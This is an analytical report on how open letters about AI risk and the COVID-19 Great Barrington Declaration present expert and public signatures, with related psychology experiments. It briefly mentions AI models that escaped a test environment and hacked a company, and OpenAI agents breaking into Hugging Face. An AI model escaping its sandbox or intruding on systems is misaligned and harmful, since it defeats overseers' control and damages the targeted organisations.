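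Labelling was practical partly because CAIS did not publish everyone who filled in the form. Someone helping with the launch said online that the organisers set a bar for publication because they thought it would give the statement more authority. They also asked signers to confirm a work email address. These checks took time, and one supporter complained that new signatures were appearing too slowly. He added that most academics would never work with Geoffrey Hinton, so knowing who at their own university had signed would be more useful to them. That is a good argument for publishing less famous names, with their affiliations.

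The distinction between the labels is not always clear. Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were all running leading AI companies, but the Center for AI Safety listed Hassabis and Amodei as AI scientists and Altman under other figures. The most likely explanation is that Hassabis and Amodei had published AI research, while Altman came from start-ups and investing. Two more chief executives, Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque, have the same label as Altman, which is consistent with this explanation.

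Other cases are harder to predict. CAIS lists James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society, as an AI scientist, but not Marian Croak, a Google vice president in charge of its centre for responsible AI. CAIS may have had a good reason for each decision, but readers can't check because the list doesn't define either label.

Whether Hassabis and Amodei belong in a category depends on what it is for, so a category needs a rule. They belong in one that identifies people who understand the technology, but not in one that identifies people who can judge it without a commercial interest. According to their listed titles, twelve of the first 29 AI scientists worked for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or xAI, so a reader who took "AI Scientists" to mean independent academics would be wrong about those twelve. CAIS prints each person's position above the label,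 so a careful reader can correct for this, unless they only count labels.

### Leading with organisations

FLI gave organisations the most prominent place in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which followed its meeting in New Orleans. Visitors see the logos of 42 organisations before any individual's name. The first four belong to the Institute for Family Studies (a conservative research group), the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the US labour movement), the Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers, so the coalition's political range is obvious from the start.

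A logo shows that whoever speaks for an organisation approved of the declaration, which may matter a lot to legislators if the organisation is a large union. But it doesn't show how many members agree, or whether anyone asked them. The number of logos is also a poor measure of support, since a national teachers' union and a small advocacy group get one each, while Common Cause has one for the national organisation and one for its California branch. FLI and Ekō, which help run the campaign, are also among the 42.

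Members of the public sign through Ekō's short form, which doesn't ask for their occupation. Ekō says in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that FLI's coalition asked it to help make the declaration "the largest public campaign on AI in history". Ekō hopes the signatures will give lawmakers a political mandate.

Unlike a list of principles, the appeal beside the form opens with an attack on "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman". It links to the declaration as a separate document. Some people probably sign because they dislike the billionaires, without reading the positions that the New Orleans meeting approved one by one. Their signatures are better evidence of support for Ekō's appeal than for the full declaration. It is also unclear whether the coalition's conservative members would have opened with that attack.

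In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute displayed a signature count beside several of its open letters but the word "Hidden" beside this one, which is odd for a campaign that depends on numbers. The institute may have been waiting for a more impressive number, or it may not have combined Ekō's signatures with its own. Without a total, the public signatures couldn't yet help anyone estimate public support.

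### Leading with an audience

Team Human, a campaign that CAIS was running in autumn 2026, relies on people with large audiences. Its two-sentence statement asks for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* describes the leaders as online creators with "300M+ subscribers" and lists a subscriber count beside each channel. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83.1 million, and the educational channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million.

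The 300 million figure appears to be the sum of these counts, since the first 21 channels add up to about 276 million. If so, somebody who subscribes to five of the channels counts five times. Rober's subscribers make up more than a quarter of the figure. Subscribing to a channel also doesn't indicate agreement with the statement.

The 300 million figure is still a useful measure of how many people might hear about the campaign. But it appears at the top of the page, where other statements put a signature total, so a hurried visitor could easily mistake it for a measure of support.

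The creators don't present themselves as experts on AI. They refer to "a chorus of experts" in their statement, and on the website they say they are joining "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state", with a link to the superintelligence statement. This is a sensible division of work, since the experts supply the knowledge and the creators supply the audience. But the description is misleading because the superintelligence statement had eight Nobel laureates at the end of October 2025. Almost all of the "hundreds" must therefore be AI experts or heads of state.

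Some creators also explain why they signed, which readers couldn't learn from a subscriber count. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines mentions the AI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. The last two reasons have little to do with losing control of AI, the statement's own reason for a slowdown.

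The most useful thing Team Human collects may be the signer's postcode, which it uses to send the signature to the signer's representative. A legislator can't do much with 50,000 signatures from all over the world, but might well notice 500 from one district. The legislator can also compare that number with the district's rough population, although the signers are self-selected. Ekō asks only for a country, so it can't match signatures to representatives in this way.

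### Job titles without categories

CAIS dropped its two labels for signers in the MisAnthropic Statement, which it published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers say Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly by early December.

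*The MisAnthropic Statement* has a single list, with a title and usually an affiliation under each name. The first five signers are the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Two Nobel laureates and a Turing Award winner come next. So the organisers put variety ahead of prizes, while The Next Web, a technology news site, did the opposite with a headline about "Nobel and Turing winners". The titles on the page show that the two Nobel prizes were for economics and physics.

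When a letter accuses a company, signers' titles are more useful than a category of AI scientists, because the most important thing to know about some signers is whether they have worked for a competitor. Babuschkin's title mentions xAI, which competes with Anthropic. CAIS labeled him under "AI Scientists" in 2023, and readers would not learn of the xAI connection from that label without the title above it.

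Job titles don't clearly show which camps the signers come from, though, and the mix of camps was the list's main appeal. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that the signers included safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said they "disagree on almost everything". But the list describes Guillaume Verdon only as founder and chief executive of Extropic. Readers who don't recognise his pseudonym, Beff Jezos, won't know that he founded an accelerationist movement, or why it is surprising to see his name next to Max Tegmark's.

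Anyone can fill in the form, which requires a name and an email address and has optional boxes for a title and an affiliation. CAIS then emails the person to confirm the signature, which checks the email address but not the title. Some labels probably come straight from the form. For example, Baburam Bhattarai appears as "Former Prime Minister of Nepal, Society of Nepalese Architects", which looks like the title and affiliation boxes joined together.

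About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed five days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The statement's page names only 92 of them, so CAIS seems to display a selection. A short list is easier to read, and the 92 signers' titles give a good idea of who they are. But readers can't tell how many of the other 900 or so know anything about Anthropic or AI. FLI's single total for the superintelligence statement has the same problem.

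The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) could also have made its own role clearer. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS says it "joined a rare coalition", but in its newsletter it acknowledges that it led the statement. Hendrycks is listed last, with his position at CAIS but no indication that he organised the statement. The Red Lines organisers also listed themselves last, but labelled themselves as organisers.

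### Linking signers to their research

About a dozen of the 92 people on the MisAnthropic list are mathematicians. Mathematicians had already produced a statement with much more thorough identity checks, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. It began at a September 2025 workshop at the Lorentz Center, a scientific meeting venue in Leiden. According to the center, sixteen participants then spent eight months writing it, with comments from other mathematicians.

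The authors published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. They worry that AI produces convincing but faulty proofs, uses people's work without credit, and could make mathematicians dependent on expensive private systems. They don't ask for a ban. The press release, published as Silicon Reckoner's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026), summarises their requests to four groups:

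- Mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work, take responsibility for their results and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful projects.
- Universities, journals and other research organisations should adopt policies on AI, and give researchers access to legal help when they negotiate with companies.
- Governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public alternatives to commercial systems.
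- Companies that collaborate with mathematicians should meet ordinary academic standards.

Working mathematicians know a lot about the first two subjects, but not necessarily more than other citizens about regulating an industry, so a badge identifying researchers is more informative for some of these requests than for others.

The Leiden Declaration had a little over 130 signers when it appeared, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Anyone aged 16 or over may sign, whatever their profession. Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* lets researchers log in with ORCID, a service that gives each researcher a unique number to distinguish people with similar names. Everyone else can use an emailed link that expires after 20 minutes.

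Signers can then receive three kinds of badge, which Leiden Declaration's *Terms of participation* explains unusually clearly:

- An ORCID badge links to the signer's public profile.
- An email badge gives the academic domain of the signer's address, but does not confirm the affiliation they typed in.
- An identity badge means that a moderator found outside evidence, such as a university web page that names the person and matches the affiliation.

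None of these badges shows that someone is a mathematician. Anyone can register with ORCID, and a master's student and the head of a technology company both have the ORCID badge on the declaration's list. A student in Delft has the same email badge as an associate professor in Luxembourg. ORCID's advantage is that readers can follow the link to see the person's jobs and publications, although users can fill in much of the profile themselves. At Asilomar, readers had to accept FLI's label "researcher" or look each person up.

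The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* gives a total of 4,443 signers. Of the first 100, 78 have an ORCID badge, 13 have an academic email badge and nine have neither. If these are typical, roughly 4,000 signers have some visible connection to research. FLI's list for the superintelligence statement has no comparable marks, so it can't be used to make even a rough estimate of this kind.

The Leiden Declaration gives famous names no special position on its list of signatories. Fields medallist Shigefumi Mori is number 61, well below a secondary school student. Prominent supporters such as Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz appeared in the press release instead. According to the declaration's *About this website* page, the site displays endorsements from organisations and quoted individuals separately and doesn't count them as signatures. The International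 Mathematical Union's endorsement is therefore easy to find.

Ineligible signatures still get through the checks. Organisations may not sign, but signer number 17 is Asociatia Grupul Verde, apparently a Romanian association. A moderator presumably approved its comment, since moderators review every comment before publication. But the organisers have good procedures for correcting mistakes. Signers can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. If someone reports a false signature and the case is unclear, the organisers give the apparent signer seven days to respond and remove the name if they don't. The organisers also promise not to transfer signatures to a materially different text, which protects people from appearing to support something they never read.

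In September, a group of mathematicians used a simpler criterion for their headline signers: the Fields Medal. Tao (2026) announced a declaration on mathematics and AI from 25 medallists, including himself, and invited others to add their names. Readers can check who has won the medal, so nobody has to decide who is prominent enough. Fewer than 70 people have ever won it, so the 25 are more than a third of all winners, living or dead. Few of the other lists could show what share of any group of experts signed.

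### The designs side by side

The table compares these statements with the three main cases. It leaves out the Fields medallists' declaration.

| Statement | Leading signers | Who may sign | Categories or labels | Checks | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | AI and robotics researchers | Anyone | Researchers and others | Email, filters and staff review | 5,720 (April 2026) |
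| Pause letter (2023) | AI scientists, business figures and writers | Anyone | No separate expert category | Email, filters and staff review, tightened after false signatures | More than 30,000 (by July 2024) |
| Statement on AI Risk (2023) | AI scientists and company heads | People above a bar set by CAIS | "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with titles | Work email and staff review | No total beside the list |
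| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Nobel laureates and former heads of state | People and organisations of "significant standing" | Individuals and organisations, with titles and prizes | Email and staff review | More than 300 people and 90 organisations (July 2026) |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | AI scientists, then a mix of public figures | Anyone | No separate expert category | Probably the same as FLI's other letters; Ekō's checks unknown | 71,390 on the statement's own page (July 2026); 134,015 on another FLI page (June 2026) |
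| Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | Organisations | Anyone aged 16 or over, through Ekō | Organisations shown by logo | Ekō's checks unknown | Hidden (June 2026) |
| Leiden Declaration (2026) | Authors and quoted endorsers, outside the signature list | Anyone aged 16 or over | Badges for ORCID, academic email and confirmed identity | ORCID or email, with moderation | 4,443 (2026, exact date unknown) |
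| Team Human (2026) | Online creators | Anyone | Creators shown with subscriber counts | Unknown | No signature total beside the form |
| MisAnthropic Statement (2026) | Academics and technology figures from rival camps | Anyone, though the page names only some signers | Titles and affiliations | Email confirmation | More than 1,000 (24 November 2026) |

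## How readers weigh a list that mixes experts and the public

The designs in the table above differ in how easily readers can tell how many experts signed. A careful reader needs that number to judge what the signatures are evidence for. Most readers form a quick impression from a few names and a total, and the design may affect them quite differently.

### What a careful reader can infer

Suppose an organisation publishes a letter with 1,000 signatures and doesn't label which signatories are experts. The list could contain 50 experts or 500. In a field of 5,000 people, that would be 1% or 10% of the field, and readers can't tell which from the total. A reader who recognises 20 experts knows that at least 20 signed, but not how many more did. If the organisers print "500 experts and 500 others", readers know how many experts signed, as long as the organisers sorted people correctly.

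Readers can sometimes estimate how many signatories are experts without separate categories, but only if the organisers publish everyone's name and job. They can then check 20 names at random. On a list of 1,000, the sample would include about one expert on average if the list had 50 experts and about ten if it had 500, so it would usually be enough to distinguish the two. Readers can't do this for the MisAnthropic Statement because the Center for AI Safety didn't publish all the names.

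Fifty expert signatures are the same evidence about expert opinion whether the experts sign alone or alongside 950 members of the public. If a letter counts the two groups separately, readers can use one number to judge expert opinion and the other to judge how many people care, without having to weigh one group's signatures against the other's.

Separate counts of experts and the public don't show whether the experts judged independently, which can matter more than how many signed. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to sign a letter if its central claim is true as if it is false. If ten experts decide independently, their signatures favour the claim by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, to 1. If nine simply follow the first, the ten signatures favour it by only 2 to 1.

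Even a slight correlation between experts' errors limits what a long list can add. Experts estimating the probability of a catastrophe might, perhaps because they read the same papers, make errors with a correlation of 0.1 between any two of them. Averaging *n* of their estimates would then be only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)) independent estimates. That is 8.5 for 50 experts, 9.8 for 500, and never more than ten for any number. So a reader who learns that a letter has 500 expert signers instead of 50 learns a lot about how common the view is in the field, but possibly very little about whether it is correct.

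A signatory's expertise may also not cover what the letter claims. Someone who designs image-recognition software is an AI researcher, but may have thought no more about how to enforce a treaty than a member of the public has. Even a list that perfectly separates experts from the public doesn't show how many experts declined to sign.

### Adding and averaging

Suppose 100 experts and 900 members of the public have signed a letter, and readers who only glance at the page would rate each expert's credibility at 9 out of 10 and each member of the public's at 4. The readers' impression of the whole list depends on how they combine these ratings.

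| Who is on the list | Sum of ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 experts | 900 | 9 |
| The same 100 experts and 900 others | 4,500 | 4.5 |

A reader who adds up the signatories' scores is five times as impressed by the mixed list as by the experts alone, while a reader who averages them is half as impressed, even though all the experts are still on the list. The first 25 public signatures lower the average from 9 to 8, and the first 100 lower it to 6.5.

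If the question is what experts think, both readers should have ignored the 900 public signatories. The reader who adds gives the public four times as much influence as the experts, on a subject that most of the public hasn't studied. The reader who averages trusts the experts less because of who signed beside them. Adding makes more sense as a measure of how many people care, but then there is no reason to give an expert more points than anyone else.

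If readers do average, listing researchers separately may protect the first impression, because someone who sees 100 researchers under their own heading can form a view of them before reaching the other signatories. The protection might be only partial, since a reader who then averages the two groups, weighting them equally, ends up at 6.5.

The example unrealistically assumes that readers take in all 1,000 names. Visitors to the Statement on Superintelligence saw ten names first, and most of the other signatories appeared only as part of a total. If a reader judges a list by its first ten names, it doesn't matter whether 900 or 70,000 more follow. Putting ten experts at the top of a single list might therefore give an organiser much of the benefit of listing experts and the public separately.

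### Experiments with dishes, hotels and scholarships

Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement mostly with consumer products. In the experiment most like a mixed list, from *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine buying dinnerware in a clearance sale. Some saw a set of 24 pieces, all intact. Others saw a 40-piece set with the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. Students who saw only the smaller set would pay $32.69 on average, compared with $23.25 for those who saw only the larger one. A third group saw both sets and would pay slightly more for the larger one, $32.03 against $29.70.

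Hsee argues that people who judge something alone rely on whatever they can easily evaluate, even if it isn't what matters most. Few shoppers know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that broken saucers are bad. Shoppers who see both sets can easily compare the number of usable pieces. The same pattern appeared when 69 students priced ice cream. They would pay $2.26 for seven ounces overflowing a small cup, but only $1.66 for eight ounces in a cup too big for it. In another study, 83 students thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, since $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is very little for a wool coat.

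A signature total is also hard to evaluate on its own. Hardly anyone knows whether 5,720 signatures is a good result for a set of AI principles, so readers may go by something easier to judge, such as whether they respect the names they can see. Hsee expected a box of 24 exquisite chocolates to make a better impression than the same chocolates with 16 poor ones added. He also advised speakers who expect an audience of 50 to book a small room. For the same reason, an organiser with 50 distinguished signers might limit the list to them.

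Other researchers have replicated the effect. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which retested 28 psychological findings at many sites, gave the scarf and coat scenarios to 7,646 people. On a scale from 0 to 6, the scarf giver scored 5.50 for generosity and the coat giver 4.61, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than Hsee's 0.69.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's four studies with 403 people. They found the less-is-better effect in all three, at 0.99 standard deviations for the gifts, 0.76 for the dinnerware and 0.32 for the ice cream. When people compared the options side by side, their preference for the larger one was weaker, and for the dinnerware it was too small to distinguish from no preference. The gift study has by far the most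 evidence behind it but is the least like a signature list, because it does not involve adding anything to the scarf.

Broken saucers might reasonably make a shopper wonder about the rest of the set, but a bus driver's signature isn't a defect. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) tested a fairer comparison, in which the extra item was good but less good than what was already there. Different people judged the versions with and without the extra item.

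| What people judged | Strong item alone | With the weaker item added |
|---|---|---|
| iPod and cover, plus one free song | $242.19 | $176.71 |
| Hotel with a five-star pool, plus a three-star restaurant | $108.80 a night | $92.45 a night |
| $750 fine for littering, plus two hours of community service | Severity 5.83 out of 7 | 5.22 |
| $1,750 scholarship, plus $15 for textbooks | Generosity 4.29 out of 7 | 3.34 |

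These are large effects for such small additions, and the iPod effect is probably an overestimate. Only 42 people priced the iPod, and their answers varied so much that the true difference could be anywhere from about $4 to $126. But the direction was the same in all four studies. In a small follow-up, a second five-star amenity didn't lower what people would pay for the hotel, which suggests that the restaurant lowered it because it was mediocre and not just because it was extra. By analogy, adding more experts to a list of experts shouldn't make it look worse.

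Most people who put the packages together made the opposite choice. Eleven of the 12 who imagined selling iPods included the song, 54 of 75 hotel owners advertised the restaurant, and 25 of 29 government employees added the community service. Weaver and colleagues argue that presenters consider each item separately and include anything good, while their audience forms one impression of the whole. In a later experiment, participants told to memorise each part of the scholarship came closer to adding up the parts' values, while those told to form a general impression came closer to averaging them. A journalist who reads a list name by name might therefore be more impressed by its length than a visitor who glances at it.

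An organiser is in the presenter's position. When FLI included Ekō's signatures in its total, it probably seemed obvious that more support was better.

*The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (Krüger, Mata and Ihmels, 2014) is the main challenge to this account. The researchers noticed that presenters in the original studies had compared two packages, while evaluators had seen only one. When they varied role and comparison separately, people in both roles preferred the larger package when they saw the two side by side, and were largely indifferent when they saw only one. These results suggest that a weaker item mostly fails to help, rather than doing harm.

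Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, agree that the comparison matters. In their four studies, people added the values of the items when they compared two bundles and averaged them when they judged one. One of their examples is a CV that lists a job at the Railway Credit Union alongside one at Goldman Sachs. They still found that the lesser item could hurt when people saw a bundle alone, so the two teams disagree about the situation that matters most for open letters, since most readers come across one letter at a time. An organiser who compares mock-ups of a short list and a long list before launch may well prefer the long one and learn little about how the public will react to it.

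The closest experiment to a list of signers used lists of academic articles. In *Impact of Lower Rated Journals on Economists' Judgments of Publication Lists*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Knetsch (2017) recruited economists at 44 universities. Some rated a list of publications in highly rated journals. Others rated the same list with nearly as many publications in respected but lower-rated journals added, and they thought less of the author's contribution. Economists judge such lists as part of their work, so familiarity doesn't seem to prevent the effect. But they may have been drawing a sensible conclusion, because a weaker article is some evidence about its author's ability. That reasoning doesn't apply to an open letter, where a member of the public's signature is no evidence about the value of an expert's.

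These experiments used products, penalties, scholarships or CVs, and none used an open letter. They make it plausible that many unknown names weaken the impression left by a few experts, but they don't show by how much. The drop from 9 to 4.5 in the worked example is probably far too large, since readers barely see most of the unknown names.

### Expert, celebrity and party endorsers

The same endorser can attract some readers and repel others. In October 2020, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues asked nearly 15,000 Americans how likely they would be to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and told most of them that a particular person or organisation endorsed it (*Endorsements vs. information*, 2025). Donald Trump's endorsement reduced the share who would probably get it by 9.2 percentage points on average, putting off Democrats but encouraging strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, then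 the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

Among participants who read that both men endorsed the vaccine, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The harm and partisan split from Trump's endorsement disappeared, along with the benefit of Fauci's. This is the closest thing to a test of a mixed list, and it suggests that organisers who pair scientists with polarising figures risk losing the benefit of the scientists' support. The experiment couldn't show whether people added the two effects or averaged them, because adding gives a fall of 3.7 points, averaging gives a fall of 1.9, and each effect had a margin of error of about five points.

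Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the test in spring 2021 with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama each reduced willingness to get vaccinated by about ten points. No endorser had a clearly positive effect on average, including Fauci, the basketball player LeBron James and the news anchor Jorge Ramos. Nearly half of American adults had had a dose by then, so the second test covered a different part of the population, and its results don't prove that Fauci had lost his influence in the country as a whole. They do show that a famous supporter can fail to increase willingness, or can reduce it. A celebrity may still be worth having on a letter for the news coverage.

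Neither experiment paired politicians from opposing parties, so they don't show how readers respond to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on the same list. Earlier research summarised by Baxter-King and colleagues found that a party's endorsement of a policy raises support among its own voters and lowers it among its opponents. If Bannon and Rice had equal and opposite effects of this kind, the effects would cancel out and the pair would persuade nobody. Each politician might instead reassure their own side, or the surprise of seeing them together might make readers take the subject more seriously. FLI's supporters were hoping for this last effect, which remains untested.

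The evidence on expert labels is mixed. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues asked roughly 31,000 people to choose between rules for wearing masks. Half of them saw one option labeled "Following CDC recommendations", referring to the US public health agency. The label raised support for that option from about 24% to 30%, by similar amounts in both parties. In September, when the agency was recommending a stricter and already popular rule, the same label added only 1.5 points. A three-word label can evidently change people's choices, although they may treat official guidance as something to obey and a scientist's signature as only an opinion.

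An expert label made no difference to how persuasive a message was in a newer experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), even though most participants believed the label. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message about it. The researchers told some participants that a policy expert had written it, told others that an expert AI model had, and gave the rest no author. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, more than 1,500 Americans took part, and the messages moved their views by almost ten percentage points on average.

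Expertise may matter less once readers have a good argument, but open letters often contain very little argument. The superintelligence statement is so short that most of its persuasive force has to come from the names. Labels could therefore matter more there than in the experiment, but nobody has tested this.

The most recent evidence on AI itself comes from focus groups that Engagious (2026), a consultancy, ran in August. The first script referred to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The second replaced these references with an account of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which most participants hadn't heard of. Participants in the first round had regarded future dangers as conjecture, and those in the second found them much more believable. This wasn't a randomised test, and the script changed in two ways at once, so it can't show which change mattered.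 Still, an organiser choosing between another celebrity and a clear description of a real event should probably consider the description.

### An experiment on separation itself

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same signatures in one list and in two. Running one would be fairly easy. Researchers could take a short statement on AI policy with 1,000 signatures and show each participant a single version of the page:

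| Version | Signers | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 experts | Experts only |
| 2 | 50 experts and 950 others | One unlabelled list |
| 3 | 50 experts and 950 others | Two lists with counts |
| 4 | 500 experts | Experts only |
| 5 | 500 experts and 500 others | One unlabelled list |
| 6 | 500 experts and 500 others | Two lists with counts |

Participants would then rate the statement's credibility, guess how many experts had signed, and say whether they supported the request and would sign it themselves.

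If readers average, the 50 experts should look less credible in version 2 than in version 1, and version 3 should recover at least part of the loss. If they add, version 2 should do better than version 1. The guesses would show whether people notice the counts at all. Comparing versions 3 and 6 would show whether they care about the number of experts or only about the heading "researchers". Each person should see only one version, because people seem to judge a list differently when they can compare it with another.

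The researchers would need about 400 people for each version, or 2,400 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions. That is only slightly more people than were surveyed in the poll FLI commissioned for the superintelligence statement. The researchers could also record each participant's political party and vary whether the first few names come from one political side or both.

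A simpler version could use real signature counts. Researchers could tell some participants that 5,720 people had signed the Asilomar principles, and tell others that 1,797 researchers and 3,923 other people had. Real petitions are practical to use in such work, and psychologists have already used the Global Warming Petition in experiments on misinformation. FLI could run the test itself by showing visitors different versions of a signing page and counting how many sign each one.

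### The case against separation

Separate lists may suggest to members of the public that their signatures count for less. "Other Endorsers", the heading FLI used in 2015, identifies people only as not belonging to the main group. Someone who signs because AI threatens their job has a stake in the outcome that many researchers don't, and might resent being put in a leftover category. The problem is worse for the superintelligence statement, which makes public buy-in a condition for ending the prohibition, so it would be odd to list the public as "others".

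It isn't clear how many people are put off by being listed as "other endorsers", but 17,190 had signed that way in one early copy of the autonomous weapons letter, so many evidently didn't mind. The heading "Members of the public", with its own total, would better describe what those signers contribute, and organisers could display that total as prominently as the number of experts.

Organisers may worry more about drawing attention to how few experts signed. If a letter has 50 experts among 1,000 signers, separate counts make it easy for a critic to say that 95% of the signers have no relevant expertise. Some readers might even make the serious mistake of taking the other 5% as the share of all experts who agree with the letter. Organisers can reduce that risk by giving the number of experts without a percentage.

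For readers, the objection that a separate count would show too few experts is mostly an argument for counting them separately. If readers would be disappointed to learn that only 50 of 1,000 signatories are experts, the single total impresses them only because they don't know this. Readers have no reason to accept a single total, though it is understandable that an organiser would prefer one.

Careful readers may also become suspicious of organisers who don't list experts separately from the public. Suppose readers know that a list could contain anywhere from 0 to 500 experts, with every number equally likely, and that organisers with more than 250 always publish the figure. Readers would then expect a list without a figure to contain about 125 experts. Organisers with 150 or 200 would therefore look better if they published the number. Once they do, readers would lower their expectations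 again, and this would repeat until only organisers with very few experts had anything to gain from a single list.

A single list doesn't prove that an organiser has few experts to show. Sorting signers takes staff time, and organisers may want to present their supporters as one coalition. Either reason could explain why FLI stopped listing researchers separately after 2017. Still, readers who haven't seen how many experts signed shouldn't assume that many did.

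## Separate expert and public counts in climate and COVID-19 petitions

A separate count of experts is only useful if it counts people with expertise in the subject. The organisers of two well-known science petitions published such counts, but neither was good evidence of expert opinion. The Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 petition against COVID-19 lockdowns, counted people as scientists if they chose that option on a form. The Global Warming Petition Project, which denies that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic warming, sorted signers by their degrees, but most of the degrees had little to do with the climate.

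### Three options on a form

The Great Barrington Declaration came out of a private gathering on 3 October 2020 at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank in Massachusetts. The epidemiologists Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford wrote it with Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist at Stanford. They proposed "Focused Protection", under which governments would shield old and sick people while everyone else lived normally and built up immunity by catching the virus.

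An archived copy of the *Great Barrington Declaration* website (2023) shows the three authors first, then more than 40 co-signers with their job titles, then a form open to anyone. People signed as a "Concerned Citizen", as one of the "Medical and Public Health Scientists" or as a "Medical practitioner". The form asked for a name, postcode, country and email address, but not for a qualification, employer or field.

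The organisers displayed a count for each category. The table's first row comes from Ahmed (2020), *Climate Science Denial Network Behind Great Barrington Declaration*; the second from LSE's Grantham Research Institute; and the last two from Ioannidis (2022), *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*.

| Date | Scientists | Medical practitioners | Concerned citizens | Scientists' share |
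|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2020 | over 5,000 | 11,267 | over 155,000 | 3% |
| 16 October 2020 | 10,669 | 29,551 | 538,630 | 1.8% |
| 2 April 2021 | 13,796 | 41,895 | 764,172 | 1.7% |
| 25 November 2021 | 15,019 | 44,541 | 811,461 | 1.7% |

If the categories were accurate, these counts would be much more informative than the November 2021 total of 871,021. Separating practitioners from scientists was also sensible, because a family doctor may know a lot about treating patients and little about how epidemics spread. But the organisers were less careful with their own co-signers, listing professors of finance, philosophy and human geography under a heading that refers to medical and public health scientists and medical practitioners.

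### False names and self-declared scientists

Nafeez Ahmed, a British journalist, tested the form within days of the launch by signing as a scientist, and he received an automated confirmation email. According to the Washington Examiner (2020), he called himself "Mad Scientist", posed as a professor and invented a Harvard doctorate.

In *Coronavirus*, a report for The Independent, Ng found dozens of false names on the Great Barrington Declaration. One was "Dr Person Fakename", and at least seven signatures used the name of Dr Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients. Sky News found 18 self-declared homeopaths who had signed as medical practitioners, according to The Hill's *White House officials promote herd immunity declaration signed by fake names*. It also found more than 100 therapists, and The Berkshire Edge's *‘Great Barrington Declaration’ and AIER feeling heat on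 both sides* mentions one whose expertise was Mongolian throat singing. The homeopaths may have been sincere, since the form didn't explain who counted as a medical practitioner.

AIER's staff said they were deleting the hoax signatures, which they blamed on opponents. Its editorial director, Jeffrey Tucker, told the Washington Examiner that there had been "perhaps 250 total" hoaxes and estimated a false positive rate of 0.1%. Bhattacharya said the authors did "not have the resources to audit each signature".

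The complaint about hoaxers is fair, and 250 false entries would not have changed the totals much. Even if all of them were in the two expert categories, they would have been only about 1.5% of the roughly 16,000 people listed in them at the time. But staff could delete only the false entries they noticed, and a supporter who exaggerated their credentials under an ordinary name would have been far harder to spot than an entry such as "Dr Fakename".

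The size of the public category makes this worse. If 1% of the laypeople who had signed by November 2021 had chosen the scientist option, whether by mistake or to help the cause, those roughly 8,200 people would make up more than half of the 15,019 "scientists". A small error rate among the public can therefore make the expert count unreliable while hardly affecting the public count.

Before the hoaxes became news, journalists had treated the expert counts as fact. Lenzer's *Covid-19*, a news report for the medical journal BMJ, opened with "thousands" of medical practitioners and public health scientists. Afterwards the false names made headlines, and several health experts told Sky News that the declaration misrepresented how much support it had in medicine. Nobody seems to have measured how this affected readers' trust. But Ahmed's criticism shows that the larger count was the vulnerable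 part. He accepted that the declaration reflected the views of the 38 distinguished scientists who first signed it, and disputed only the claim that 5,000 more agreed.

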